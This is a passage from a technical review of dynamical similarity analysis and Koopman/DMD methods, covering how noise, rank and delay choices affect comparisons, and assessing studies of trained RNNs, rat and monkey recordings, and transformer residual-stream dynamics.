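Guilhot and colleagues used delays that cover 193 of the 200 time steps they analyzed in each trial. Each trial therefore supplies at most eight delay vectors, each describing almost the whole trial. A comparison based on these vectors depends heavily on the overall course of a trial and less on how one state leads to the next.

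### How scores change with the settings

Ostrow and colleagues varied the delays and the rank for ten flip-flop networks. Predictions improved as both increased, then levelled off. They infer that the exact choice of delays and rank matters little, but they measured only how well the operators predicted activity and did not report how the distances between networks changed. For the ring cut into a line, they say that much larger models gave the same result.

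Huang and colleagues tested the comparison itself on systems with 20 variables, observing only two of them. InputDSA grouped the systems poorly by their internal dynamics when the rank was too low. The grouping became nearly perfect once the rank was high enough to capture the main components, even if it was still below 20, and small further increases changed little. The number of delays also mattered little within a reasonable range. Grouping by input hardly depended on the rank or the number of delays.

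The choice of settings mattered more for the three decision models with matched averages and noise. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tried a grid of settings and found that poor choices of delays and rank could keep DSA from separating the models. Their main comparison uses DSA's best settings, which they could identify only because they knew the right answer.

Guilhot and colleagues chose their DSA settings by searching for the values at which DSA behaved most as they wanted on simulated Lorenz attractors. With those settings, DSA slightly outperformed CKA and Procrustes distance on the same simulations. This is weak evidence for DSA, because the other two measures had no comparable settings to tune. The test on trained RNNs is fairer in this respect, since they reused the settings without further tuning. They also report that other settings changed the size of their effects but not the overall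 pattern.

One of these simulations also shows that a stable score can be inaccurate. Guilhot and colleagues added different samples of noise to two copies of one trajectory, then reduced the noise to a quarter of its original level. The DSA score changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. But DSA remained furthest from zero, the correct score for identical underlying trajectories. Both copies had equally strong noise, so the simulation did not measure the bias that arises when a clean model is compared with a noisy recording.

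### Choosing the rank and the delays

Researchers often fit the operator on some trials and choose the settings that best predict the remaining trials. Huang and colleagues score predictions by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the average size of the prediction error divided by the average size of the change from one step to the next. A MASE below 1 means the operator predicts better than repeating the present value.

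They combine this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes large operators:

AIC = ln(mean squared error) + 2(r² + 1)/N

Here r is the rank and N is the number of predictions. With N = 10,000, increasing the rank from 20 to 50 raises the penalty by 0.42, so the increase is worthwhile only if the squared error falls by more than a third. Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the rank at which the AIC and MASE curves flatten out, and then a number of delays that gives a low MASE at that rank.

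FastDSA chooses the rank using a threshold that Gavish and Donoho derived in 2014 from random matrix theory, which avoids fitting an operator for every candidate rank. The singular values of a large n × n matrix of independent noise with standard deviation σ extend up to about 2√n σ. The threshold is slightly higher, at about 2.31√n σ, because components below it add more noise than signal. If σ is unknown, the method estimates it from the median singular value, and the threshold is then about 2.86 times that median. These factors are different for matrices that aren't square.

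Behrad and colleagues tested the threshold on the Lorenz system, projecting its three variables onto 128 observed dimensions. The threshold correctly gave a rank of 3, even with moderate noise. AIC and the related Bayesian information criterion (BIC) had a visible bend at 3 but kept falling at higher ranks, so choosing their minimum would have given too high a rank.

The threshold is less well justified for delay-embedded data, because the theory assumes independent errors, whereas a Hankel matrix repeats each noisy value. Behrad and colleagues therefore tested this case, again with the Lorenz system. They found that the chosen rank was close to the point where prediction error stopped falling quickly, both for constant noise and for noise that grew with the signal.

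With little noise, the threshold tends to set the rank too high, because the median singular value then reflects weak signal components instead of noise. In the test that turned a ring into a line, the ranks were 156, 174, 68 and 29 in order of increasing noise, so the distances at different noise levels came from operators of very different sizes.

When two systems have different estimated ranks, fastDSA uses the larger one for both. In the Lorenz simulations, prediction error rose quickly when the rank was too low, while a rank slightly too high did little harm. In a large collection, however, this rule can mean comparing one network with a second at rank 60 and with a third at rank 100, so the triangle inequality is no longer guaranteed. Using the largest estimated rank for every comparison restores the guarantee but adds estimation error.

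Behrad and colleagues found no reliable way to choose delays automatically. They compared several methods on Lorenz data by how well DMD reconstructed held-out activity using the delays each method chose. A grid search with BIC gave the smallest error, but it was slow and often chose the largest number of delays allowed. Methods based on mutual information and false nearest neighbours took less than a second on 1,000 points, but their relative errors were about 0.18 to 0.35.

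### Spurious eigenvalues and residual DMD

The eigenvalue of −0.32 in the noisy two-delay fit corresponds to nothing in the original unit. Spurious eigenvalues can also appear without noise. For example, a limited set of waves gives a false eigenvalue of 0 for the doubling map.

Residual DMD, which Colbrook and colleagues developed, checks each eigenvalue separately. If φ is the approximate eigenfunction for λ, and y_k is the state one step after x_k, the squared residual is

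res² = Σ |φ(y_k) − λφ(x_k)|² / Σ |φ(x_k)|²

An exact eigenfunction has a residual of 0. The false eigenvalue of the doubling map has a residual of 1, because the residual uses the actual next value of the wave, including the part the regression discarded. An analyst can remove eigenvalues with large residuals before computing a spectral distance.

The residual check has limits for neural recordings. If the data are stationary (their statistics do not change over time), least squares makes the residual equal to √(1 − |λ|²), so it gives no information beyond the eigenvalue's magnitude. Even the correct eigenvalue of the clean, randomly driven unit, 0.9, has a residual of 0.44, because no observable can predict the new noise. The residual is more informative for trials that start from varied states and settle with little noise. The analyst should also compute it on held-out trials, because a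 model with enough observables can fit its training data with zero residuals.

### Accurate prediction is not enough

For the noisy recording of the single unit, the wrong coefficient of 0.72 predicts the next recorded value better than the true coefficient of 0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.60 compared with 0.64. Choosing settings by one-step prediction therefore cannot remove this bias, even on held-out data.

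Predictions over two steps can reveal this bias. Regressing each noisy value on the value two steps earlier gives a coefficient of 0.65, but squaring the fitted one-step coefficient of 0.72 gives only 0.52. For the clean recording, both methods give 0.81. A mismatch can also arise because the fit is missing part of the state or because the system is nonlinear, so it doesn't identify noise as the cause.

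Slow activity makes a model's predictions look better than they are. If successive values have a correlation of 0.99, predicting that each value will equal the one before it explains 98 percent of the variance. Persistent unobserved inputs can also improve predictions while distorting the estimated operator.

### A working protocol

The following steps reduce the risk of mistaking these effects for a difference between systems:

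1. **Match the data.** Use the same time step, smoothing, number of recorded units and amount of data for every system. When comparing an RNN with a brain recording, simulate spikes or measurement noise for the RNN before fitting.
2. **Choose settings without using the expected result.** Hold out whole trials, because neighbouring delay vectors share most of their values. Then use one set of delays and one rank for all systems.
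3. **Measure a noise floor.** Split the trials of each system into random halves and compute the distance between them. Compare it with distances between halves of different systems, so that every fit uses the same amount of data.
4. **Repeat the comparison over a range of settings.** Report whether the distances between systems stay above the noise floor and whether their order changes.
5. **Include known cases.** A network run again from other starting states should be close to itself, and a network with different attractors should be farther away. Shuffling the time steps gives another useful control, since it destroys the dynamics but leaves the set of states unchanged.
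6. **Compute a geometric measure on the same data.** If Procrustes distance separates the systems just as well, the result does not demonstrate any advantage of comparing dynamics.

Huang and colleagues tested the noise floor on their simulated systems. The distance between halves of one recording was similar to that between separate runs with the same dynamics, and both were much smaller than the distance between different systems. For the input scores from DMD with control, however, halves of the same recording were about as far apart as different systems, which correctly showed that the method had failed.

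An estimate can be biased even when the noise floor is low. Both halves of the noisy single-unit recording give about 0.72, so they appear consistent even though both values are wrong. The data therefore need matching as well.

An analyst can test the whole procedure by applying the planned preprocessing and settings to simulations with known dynamics and checking whether the distances recover the known similarities. The test is most useful if the simulated noise, number of neurons and number of trials resemble those of the real recording. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, which Versteeg and colleagues released in 2025, provides simulated datasets and quality measures for models of neural activity.

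## Findings in trained recurrent networks and brain recordings

Even with matched data and careful settings, a similarity score can reflect a network's inputs instead of what the network has learned. *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues, 2024) compared five recurrent architectures on six cognitive tasks. DSA separated most pairs of tasks even in untrained networks with random weights, so those differences came from the structure of the inputs. Training then made some pairs easier to separate and others harder.

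A finding is therefore more convincing if researchers knew the right answer in advance, or if evidence other than the score supports it.

### Comparisons with a known answer

Training is itself a dynamical system, with the weights as the state and the learning rule as the update rule. Networks with different initial weights follow different paths, but a dynamical measure should still group them by learning rule. Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on two sets of training records, each record produced by a known learning rule.

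The first dataset, from a 2020 study by Nayebi and colleagues, contains 21 summary statistics of the weights and activity in convolutional networks, tracked over training. Each network learned by one of four rules: Adam, gradient descent with momentum, or one of two alternatives to standard backpropagation. A linear classifier using DSA distances identified the rule with 88.5 percent accuracy, and with 81 percent accuracy over a wide range of DSA settings. A linear classifier in the 2020 study had reached about 55 percent, and guessing would give about 25 percent.

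Differences in data handling may explain part of this gap. Ostrow and colleagues analyzed one task at a time and fitted each operator to a random subset of the trajectories for one rule. Pooling trajectories averages out differences between individual networks, and using a single task removes another source of variation. If the subsets overlapped, some of the test data may also have appeared in the classifier's training data. Running the earlier classifier on the same subsets would show how much of the gain comes from DSA.

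In the second set, each operator described a single network, so pooling could not help. Ostrow and colleagues trained 50 small three-layer networks with each of four rules: gradient descent, Hebbian learning and two forms of feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through random weights. The two forms of feedback alignment clustered together. When they were merged into one class, accuracy was 89 percent, while always guessing feedback alignment would give 50 percent. DSA distances therefore carry information about the learning rule, although a simpler property, such as how quickly the activity settles, might separate the rules equally well.

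In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, William Redman and colleagues first tested a case where the answer was already mathematically proven. Two optimization methods, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, are conjugate, meaning that a nonlinear change of coordinates turns one into the other. Their paths and losses look different, but their estimated Koopman eigenvalues overlapped closely and were all real and positive. The bisection method, which is not conjugate to either, had complex eigenvalues.

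To test whether these differences were significant, Redman and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the eigenvalues between two methods and recomputed the Wasserstein distance. For the two conjugate methods, 25 percent of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so the spectra did not differ significantly. When they compared either method with bisection, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one. The spectral comparison therefore correctly identified which of these simple optimizers were conjugate.

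Guilhot and colleagues had a less exact prediction, from a study of RNNs by Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, who had analyzed fixed points and found that networks build the dynamics of a combined task from those of its parts. In one of the tasks, a network receives two signals and chooses the stronger one after a delay. A combined task adds the rule that the network must choose the weaker one.

Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 RNNs on each of several schedules and compared them with networks that had learned a combined task without restrictions. Some networks first practiced all the parts of that task, others practiced only some, and a control group had no training. After pretraining, most could change only their input weights, so they had to solve the combined task with their existing recurrent weights. The fully pretrained networks should therefore be closest to the unrestricted ones, followed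 by the partly pretrained and then the untrained networks. DSA gave this order, while CKA and Procrustes distance did not.

This is modest evidence for DSA, since an arbitrary ranking of three levels would be right one time in six. The advantage also disappeared in a comparison of all schedules with one another. DSA distinguished full, partial and no overlap in the training tasks but not different degrees of partial overlap, and the two geometric measures behaved similarly. Some of the differences may come from the input weights, because DSA does not separate the effect of inputs from internal dynamics.

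They also tested whether networks with similar dynamics had similar accuracy. Only DSA showed the expected relation, explaining about 12 percent of the variance in the accuracy gap across 3,456 comparisons. These comparisons mix schedules and stages of training, so the relation may arise only because poorly trained networks are less accurate and also have different dynamics.

### Findings with support from other evidence

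Neuroscientists often train RNNs on symbolic codes, such as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking an object's category. In *Pixels over Symbols* (November 2026), Bai, Lei and colleagues asked whether these networks learn different dynamics from networks that receive images. Both kinds learned 43 tasks that involve comparing objects across several frames.

The main comparison used LSTMs, a type of gated RNN, with six random initializations per condition. Hybrid networks kept frozen recurrent weights trained on symbols, while their input and output layers were retrained on images. Measured by DSA, these hybrids were no further from image-trained networks than image-trained networks were from one another, as long as the analysis kept at least five principal components. Hybrids with random recurrent weights were much further away, so retraining the input and output layers was not enough to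 produce the match.

Behavior provides a separate check. Bai and colleagues tested 20 people on each of 12 tasks and correlated their responses with those of the networks:

| Network receiving images | Correlation with human responses | DSA distance to image-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images throughout | 0.452 | reference |
| Recurrent weights from symbols | 0.446 | within the reference range |
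| Recurrent and output weights from symbols | 0.258 | furthest above the range |
| Random recurrent weights | 0.274 | far above the range |

The networks with matching dynamics also behaved most like people. But the DSA result shows only that any remaining difference was too small to detect with these data. Each trial had six frames, so stacking three frames, for example, leaves only three transitions per trial. DSA could therefore miss a difference that develops over a longer delay.

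Huang and colleagues applied InputDSA, which estimates the effect of inputs separately from internal dynamics, to brain recordings from rats that Luo and colleagues published in 2025. The rats heard clicks from the left and right and turned towards the side with more clicks. Luo and colleagues had identified a moment in the neural activity when the animal commits to a choice, and concluded that incoming evidence drives the activity before this moment and internal dynamics dominate afterwards.

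The full dataset covers 12 rats and 115 sessions, with a median of 327 neurons per session. Huang and colleagues selected the four rats with more than 15 sessions and used the numbers of left and right clicks in each 50-millisecond bin as the input. After commitment, the fitted internal dynamics decayed more slowly and the input matrix B was smaller. Controllability energy, which measures how strongly inputs can move the state, fell by a median of about 48 percent, with a standard error of 15 percentage points.

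A one-unit system with multiplier a and input strength b shows what this fall implies. Its controllability energy over a long period is

b² / (1 − a²)

Slower decay means a larger a, which raises the energy. The fall in energy must therefore come from a weaker effect of the clicks. If a stayed the same, b would have to shrink by about 28 percent to reduce the energy by 48 percent, and if a increased, b would have to shrink even more.

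The result agrees with what Luo and colleagues concluded using a different method, although both analyses use the same recordings. The evidence that the clicks have a weaker effect is more convincing than the evidence that the internal dynamics are more persistent. After commitment, the recorded areas may receive slowly changing signals related to the coming movement. The click counts do not include these signals, so the regression could attribute their persistence to the internal dynamics. Ordinary DMD with control did not reveal the same changes, and Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to the many unrecorded neurons.

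In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol and colleagues (2024) asked which kind of learning produces activity like that of the motor cortex. They trained RNNs to control a simulated primate arm, either by supervised learning, which corrects the network's errors directly, or by reinforcement learning, which only rewards success. They compared the networks' activity with recordings of neurons in monkeys making the same movements.

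Only the networks trained by reinforcement learning matched the recordings in both geometry and dynamics, and the match depended on giving the simulated arm realistic mechanics. When a perturbation disturbed their movements, the reinforcement learning networks also adapted over a short period much as the monkeys did, while the supervised networks did not. This behavioral agreement makes it less likely that the match is an artifact of the similarity measures.

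However, it does not show that the motor cortex learns by reinforcement. Reinforcement learning makes a network produce many different movements, and this wider range of movements may matter more than the reward signal. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this explanation in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*. They used supervised learning throughout but varied how much they trained their networks before the comparison.

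Bu and colleagues used RNNs with 100 units to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Some networks first learned to reach between many points across the workspace, while others trained only on the experimental task, reaching from a center to one of eight targets. Both groups were compared with five recording sessions from each of two monkeys, using the DSA distance divided by the sum of the two operators' norms. This normalized distance averaged 0.045 for the networks with broad practice and 0.076 for the others. Within the first group, it was 0.032 for networks that practiced on 25 points and 0.052 for those that practiced on eight. Canonical correlation analysis, which compares geometry, gave a consistent ranking.

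Broad training also brought networks closer to the recordings in a task where a new target appeared after each reach, though these recordings came from a single session. But when two targets appeared together and the monkey had to plan both reaches in advance, networks trained only on that task were closer to the recordings by both measures.

Bu and colleagues conclude that the brain plans a sequence of movements as a unit, but their training procedure suggests another possible reason for the reversal. They froze the recurrent weights of the pretrained networks and trained only the part that processes the task instructions, whereas they trained every part of the networks that started from scratch. The pretrained networks may have lacked a good way to hold two targets in memory. Training their recurrent weights on the new task would test this.

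### Findings that rest mainly on the scores

Two RNNs can solve the same task with different internal dynamics. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes these differences larger or smaller by training 3,400 RNNs on four tasks. The tasks were flip-flop memory, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from velocity signals.

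For most conditions, the researchers trained 50 networks until each reached a similar error, then averaged the DSA distance over all pairs. They also measured how much the recurrent weights differed after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. To measure variation in behavior, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and took the standard deviation of the errors. The table shows how each measure of variation changed.

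| Change in training | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | less varied | more varied | less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | less varied | more varied | more varied |
| Larger network | less varied | less varied | less varied |
| Penalty favoring sparse or low-rank weights | less varied | less varied | less varied |

In feature learning, a network substantially changes its internal representations instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Larger networks normally do less feature learning, so the researchers held its strength constant in the networks used for the third row.

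The first row supports the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. In the flip-flop task, for example, the networks' dynamics became more alike as the number of bits increased. More direct evidence comes from a variant of the pulse-comparison task in which the networks also had to report the size of the difference between the pulses. They developed additional line attractors, and their DSA distances fell.

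In other cases, the fall in DSA distance has more than one possible explanation. Adding bits to the flip-flop task also adds input pulses. DSA attributes part of the input's effect to the internal dynamics, so a larger shared input could make the fitted operators more alike even if the internal dynamics were not. The researchers also kept the DSA settings fixed for each task, so they used the same rank to fit increasingly complex activity. Repeating the comparison with InputDSA and several ranks would help separate these explanations.

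The results also describe only the solutions that ordinary training finds. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks with a penalty for resembling earlier ones. On every task, these networks held information in changing patterns of activity instead of attractors, and some performed better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. When trained networks differ little, the reason may therefore be a bias in the training method rather than a lack of other solutions.

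In the same paper as the rat analysis, Huang and colleagues studied differences in performance among 15 RNN agents, which they trained by reinforcement learning to find the source of a simulated odour plume. The agents sensed only the local odour and wind. The five best reached the source in 20 to 65 percent of test episodes, while the five worst never did.

The best agents responded to inputs in similar ways, as measured by InputDSA, while the worst agents differed more from one another. The internal dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups. Inputs also drove more dimensions of network activity in the best agents. Huang and colleagues compare this pattern to the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that successful solutions resemble one another while failures vary.

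But an agent's movements determine what it senses next, so an agent that loses the plume receives little odour, which makes its input matrix hard to estimate. Estimation error alone could then make the unsuccessful agents look different from one another. Giving all the agents the same recorded sequence of odour and wind would remove this problem. The lack of a significant difference in internal dynamics is also weak evidence that the dynamics were the same, since each group had only five agents.

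Inputs may also explain the result for Mamba, a state-space model whose update rule depends on its current input. Guilhot and colleagues trained 64 Mamba models on each of the schedules they had used for RNNs. The models learned the combined task 2.7 times as fast as the RNNs, but most schedules left them at roughly the same DSA distance from the unrestricted models. Even untrained models were about as close as many trained ones. Only the models that were limited to changing their input weights were much further away.

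Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's initial dynamics are already rich enough for these simple tasks, so training mainly changes how later layers use the state. This would make Mamba similar to a reservoir network, whose recurrent weights stay random. They describe the finding as exploratory and say it needs confirmation.

The models in the exceptional group had random recurrent weights, like the untrained models, and differed from them only in their input weights. Their large DSA distance must therefore come from a change in how inputs affect the state. If DSA is this sensitive to inputs, the similarity among the other groups may partly reflect inputs that hardly changed. CKA and Procrustes distance did not show the same pattern, and, unlike for the RNNs, there was no fixed-point analysis to check it against.

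Redman and colleagues also compared training dynamics in cases with no known answer. They first compared networks with 5, 10 and 40 hidden units learning to recognize handwritten digits. The Koopman eigenvalues of the smallest and largest networks looked different, and the distances were significant in one statistical test. In the shuffle test, however, 55 percent of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so the evidence that narrow and wide networks have non-conjugate training dynamics is weak.

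Redman and colleagues also compared two convolutional networks, LeNet and the deeper ResNet-20, in windows of 100 training steps. In both, the dynamics were most distinctive in the first window and changed little after about 700 steps. This agrees with an earlier study by Frankle and colleagues, which used losses and gradients to divide early training into stages. The two networks' spectra differed significantly in each of the first four windows. Redman and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but LeNet was trained on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on color photographs, so the data could explain the difference equally well.

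Their last comparison involved grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it performs well on new ones. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Limiting the overall size of the weights prevented grokking. Over the first 100 steps, the restricted models had a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle, while the unrestricted models had a pair outside it, which indicates growth.

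Redman and colleagues suggest that such differences might be used to predict grokking. But the restriction stops the weights from growing, so it could move these eigenvalues whether or not it also prevents grokking. A fairer test would compare unrestricted models that later grok with unrestricted models that do not.

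## Transformers and large language models

In the grokking experiment, Redman and colleagues treated a transformer's weights as the state and its training steps as time. Comparing what trained transformers compute requires a different state and a different kind of time. The choice is not obvious, because a standard transformer has no recurrent state that one rule updates repeatedly.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Layer ℓ adds an update to what it receives:

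x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) holds the vectors of all the tokens. Part of the update, called attention, changes each token's vector using those of earlier tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again.

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) distinguishes three "clocks" for measuring time: layers, training steps and generated tokens. Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, add a fourth, the number of loops. The table shows which assumptions of Koopman theory and delay embedding hold when time is measured in layers, tokens or loops.

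| Assumption | Layers | Tokens | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is the same at every step | no | yes | yes |
| The next state depends only on the present one | if the state includes every token's vector | if the state is the whole text so far, apart from random sampling | yes, for a fixed prompt |
| The number of dimensions stays fixed | yes, for a fixed prompt | no | yes, for a fixed prompt |
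| Trajectories can be long | no, 6 to about 100 steps | yes | yes |

### Layers as time

The Koopman operator describes the repeated application of one rule, but each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. Suppose a one-unit network doubles its state in the first layer and halves it in the second. Starting from 1, the state goes to 2 and back to 1, and a single multiplier fitted to both steps is 0.8. A network that halves first and doubles second also gives 0.8. This multiplier would suggest decay, although both networks return the state to its starting value, and it can't distinguish one network from the other.

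Delay embedding has the same problem. A stack from layers 1 to 10 and one from layers 11 to 20 come from different rules, so they can differ even if they start from the same state.

Fitting a separate operator to each layer avoids this mixing but leaves conjugacy almost without content. Let F_ℓ and G_ℓ be the layers of two networks with equal depth and width, and suppose every layer has a continuous inverse. Choose any relabelling h₀ of the initial states, and define the later ones by

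h_(ℓ+1) = G_ℓ ∘ h_ℓ ∘ F_ℓ⁻¹

Then h_(ℓ+1)(F_ℓ(x)) = G_ℓ(h_ℓ(x)) at every layer, so the two networks match whatever they compute. If the relabelling must also respect inputs and outputs, the only added condition is that the networks compute the same function. A comparison across layers shows how the networks reach their answers only if the analyst limits how h may change from layer to layer.

### Tokens as time

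If each token is treated as a time step, the weights stay the same at every step, but the state is the whole text so far, not just the vector of the latest token, because attention can use any earlier token. The state therefore grows with each token and, as Farid points out, never returns to an earlier value, so strictly speaking there are no fixed points or periodic orbits.

Repetition loops, in which a model keeps writing the same phrase, look like periodic orbits only if one considers just the most recent tokens. In experiments by Farid on the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia, the model's preference for the repeated token over the most likely alternative grew as the loop continued, then levelled off. Each early repetition therefore made the loop harder to leave, which could not happen if the state had returned to where it was.

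Each token is an input to the model. When the model generates text, it produces its own inputs, and this feedback makes the effect of the inputs hard to separate from the model's internal dynamics.

Several studies fit operators over tokens anyway, but for purposes other than comparing models. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) fits one operator to accurate responses and another to hallucinated ones, then classifies a new response by which operator predicts it better. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) analyzes the same kind of classifier. Both use embeddings of the generated text, so two models that wrote identical text would give identical operators, even if they produced it differently. *ReLaX* (2025) instead applies DMD to the hidden states of reasoning models, to improve their exploration.

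### How well sequence models learn delay embeddings

Delay embedding can also serve as a theory of what sequence models do internally. Attention forms weighted sums of past inputs, so a transformer can build its own delay embedding. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested this on the Lorenz system. They compared one-layer transformers with the linear recurrent unit, a state-space model whose internal state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). They gave each model one of the system's three variables, with added noise, and trained it to predict the next value.

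A good embedding should contain the two variables that are not given to the model, keep neighbouring states together, and leave little uncertainty about the future. The researchers measured all three properties every 50 rounds of training, in about 25 networks of each type and size. The state-space models had better embeddings even before training. The transformers' embeddings started much worse but gradually approached the same quality.

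Networks with better embeddings tended to predict better. The correlation was 0.76 when embedding quality was measured by how well a nonlinear decoder recovered the hidden variables, and 0.64 when it was measured by the overlap between neighbourhoods. The state-space models predicted slightly better overall but were more sensitive to noise, which Ostrow and colleagues attribute to redundancy that distorts the attractor.

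The result shows that a transformer can learn to recover a hidden state from past observations when the data come from a system with a low-dimensional attractor. Text has no known attractor of this kind, and the next word is not a deterministic function of a few hidden variables, so the experiment does not justify applying Takens' theorem to a language model. The experiment also measured how well each model reconstructed the Lorenz system, and two models could do this equally well using different computations.

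### One operator per topic

The most detailed application of DMD across layers is *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026). They ran seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each model and subject, they used 100 questions, recorded one vector per question after each layer, and fitted a single operator of rank 100 to all the layer-to-layer steps. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which gives 3,600 steps per subject.

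They measured the prediction error as a fraction of the next state's length, and computed the variance explained as 1 minus the square of this error. For Qwen2.5-3B, the averages over all subjects were:

| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| First | −0.04 |
| Second | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.48 |
| Interior, from layer 3 to layer 33 | about 0.99 |
| Last | 0.73 |

Kayal and Dashti conclude that the model is nearly linear in its interior and strongly nonlinear at its boundaries. But each layer adds an update to a state that is often much larger, so predicting no change already works well. On five subjects, the fitted operator had an average error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting no change. Since the no-change error is the relative size of the update, the operator's error is still about 78 percent as large as the average update.

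These averages are also weak evidence about the interior layers. The first three steps and the last one account for nearly half of the total error, and there is no separate no-change figure for the layers between them. A low score at the boundaries does not prove that the layers there are nonlinear, because the same operator has to fit every layer and would also fail on a linear layer that differed from the rest.

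The comparison with nonlinear observables is weak evidence too. Kernel DMD's error was at least 0.64, far worse than predicting no change, and in many settings it was above 1, which is worse than predicting zero. This suggests that the kernel suited the data badly, so nonlinear observables might still help.

To compare subjects, Kayal and Dashti take the 50 modes that contribute most to the activity and treat the subspace they span as the subject's "fingerprint". The distance between two fingerprints is

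d = √(θ₁² + … + θ₅₀²)

where the θs are the angles between the two subspaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as humanities, in 72 percent of cases, against 24 percent by chance. When they split a subject's questions into halves and computed a fingerprint from each, the two halves found each other among all 57 subjects 97 percent of the time. Some neighbours were less obvious. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all lay close to machine learning, which might reflect a shared kind of quantitative reasoning.

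However, the fingerprints may depend little on the dynamics. The category score was 0.72 with either 50 or all 100 modes. All 100 modes span a subspace that does not depend on the operator's eigenvectors, which only provide a basis for it. Because successive states are similar, this subspace is close to the one spanned by the 100 leading principal components of the states. The locations of the states may therefore be enough to identify the subject. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test such static fingerprints.

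The distance also ignores the eigenvalues. Two operators with the same modes get a distance of 0 even if one amplifies modes that the other suppresses. DSA instead keeps the eigenvalues and removes the orientation of the modes.

The fingerprints cannot be compared directly between models, because a mode is a direction in one model's residual stream, and unit 12 of one model has no counterpart in another. All seven models gave reproducible fingerprints, with category scores from 0.63 to 0.74, but this shows only that the method works similarly well in each. One could correlate two models' 57 × 57 tables of distances, as in RSA. A high correlation would mean that the models group subjects alike, but they could still answer the questions by different methods.

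### One operator per layer

In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) aim to predict, before training starts, whether it will diverge. They fit a separate operator to each layer because the layers follow different rules. Each operator predicts its layer's output from the layer's input, and each column of the data matrices is a different input.

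The main score is the fraction of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05. Such eigenvalues neither amplify nor damp activity much, so disturbances persist from layer to layer. Measured at initialization, the score predicted which runs would diverge with an AUROC of 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen run that diverged had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run that did not. The best predictor based on gradients or losses reached only 0.758, even though it used data from the first 500 training steps.

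Simply predicting that every network without normalization layers will diverge would have done almost as well, with an AUROC of about 0.989. These layers keep activity within a stable range. Of the 84 networks without them, 81 diverged, and none of the 130 networks with them did. The spectrum might therefore mainly indicate which networks have normalization.

The intervention by Kim and colleagues is better evidence that the eigenvalues matter. In a difficult setting without normalization, they added a penalty that moved the eigenvalues out of the risky range, and the share of runs that diverged fell from 67 to 12.5 percent. With other penalties that used the same amount of compute, 46 to 54 percent of runs still diverged.

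The same paper qualifies the claim that transformers are nearly linear. In LLaMA-2-7B, the error of the linear fit was 45 percent of the size of the update in early layers and 72 percent in late ones. Kim and colleagues caution that this ratio can be large merely because the update is tiny. The ratio is still a stricter measure than error relative to the whole state.

In a comparison of eigenvalue spectra across architectures, 12 percent of the eigenvalues were in the risky range for a Mamba-style model, compared with 79 percent for a transformer without normalization. But the transformers worked on a recall task and the other architectures on predicting random tokens, so architecture and task changed together. The comparison concerns stability, and it is not known in advance which of the models compute alike.

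### What simpler measures show

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) described the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B without fitting an operator. They recorded the last token's 4,096 activity values before each attention and feedforward step, which gives 64 points per text. A unit's values at successive points were highly correlated, even in the early layers. The distance between successive points grew towards the end of the network, especially in the last third.

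Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the state to other positions in the plane of its first two principal components. After displacements in the middle layers, the trajectory tended to return towards its usual path, while displacements at the first layer or near the end had more variable effects. They call this return attractor-like, but it is at most a temporary convergence, because each layer applies a different rule and only a few layers remain. They also note that such large displacements may not be realistic.

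Another finding was that individual units rotate. In a plot of each unit's activity against its gradient across layers, the path turned 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero after shuffling the layers. But almost any value that goes up and down will circle in such a plot, because it rises when its gradient is positive and falls when its gradient is negative. A better control would shuffle the activity before computing the gradients.

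A similar problem affects a result in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which computes each layer's Jacobian directly. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians were complex, which the paper interprets as rotation at every depth. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would have only about 51 real eigenvalues, so about 99 percent would be complex. Adding the identity matrix, as the residual connection does, would not change that percentage, so the paper's high percentage is not evidence of a learned rotation.

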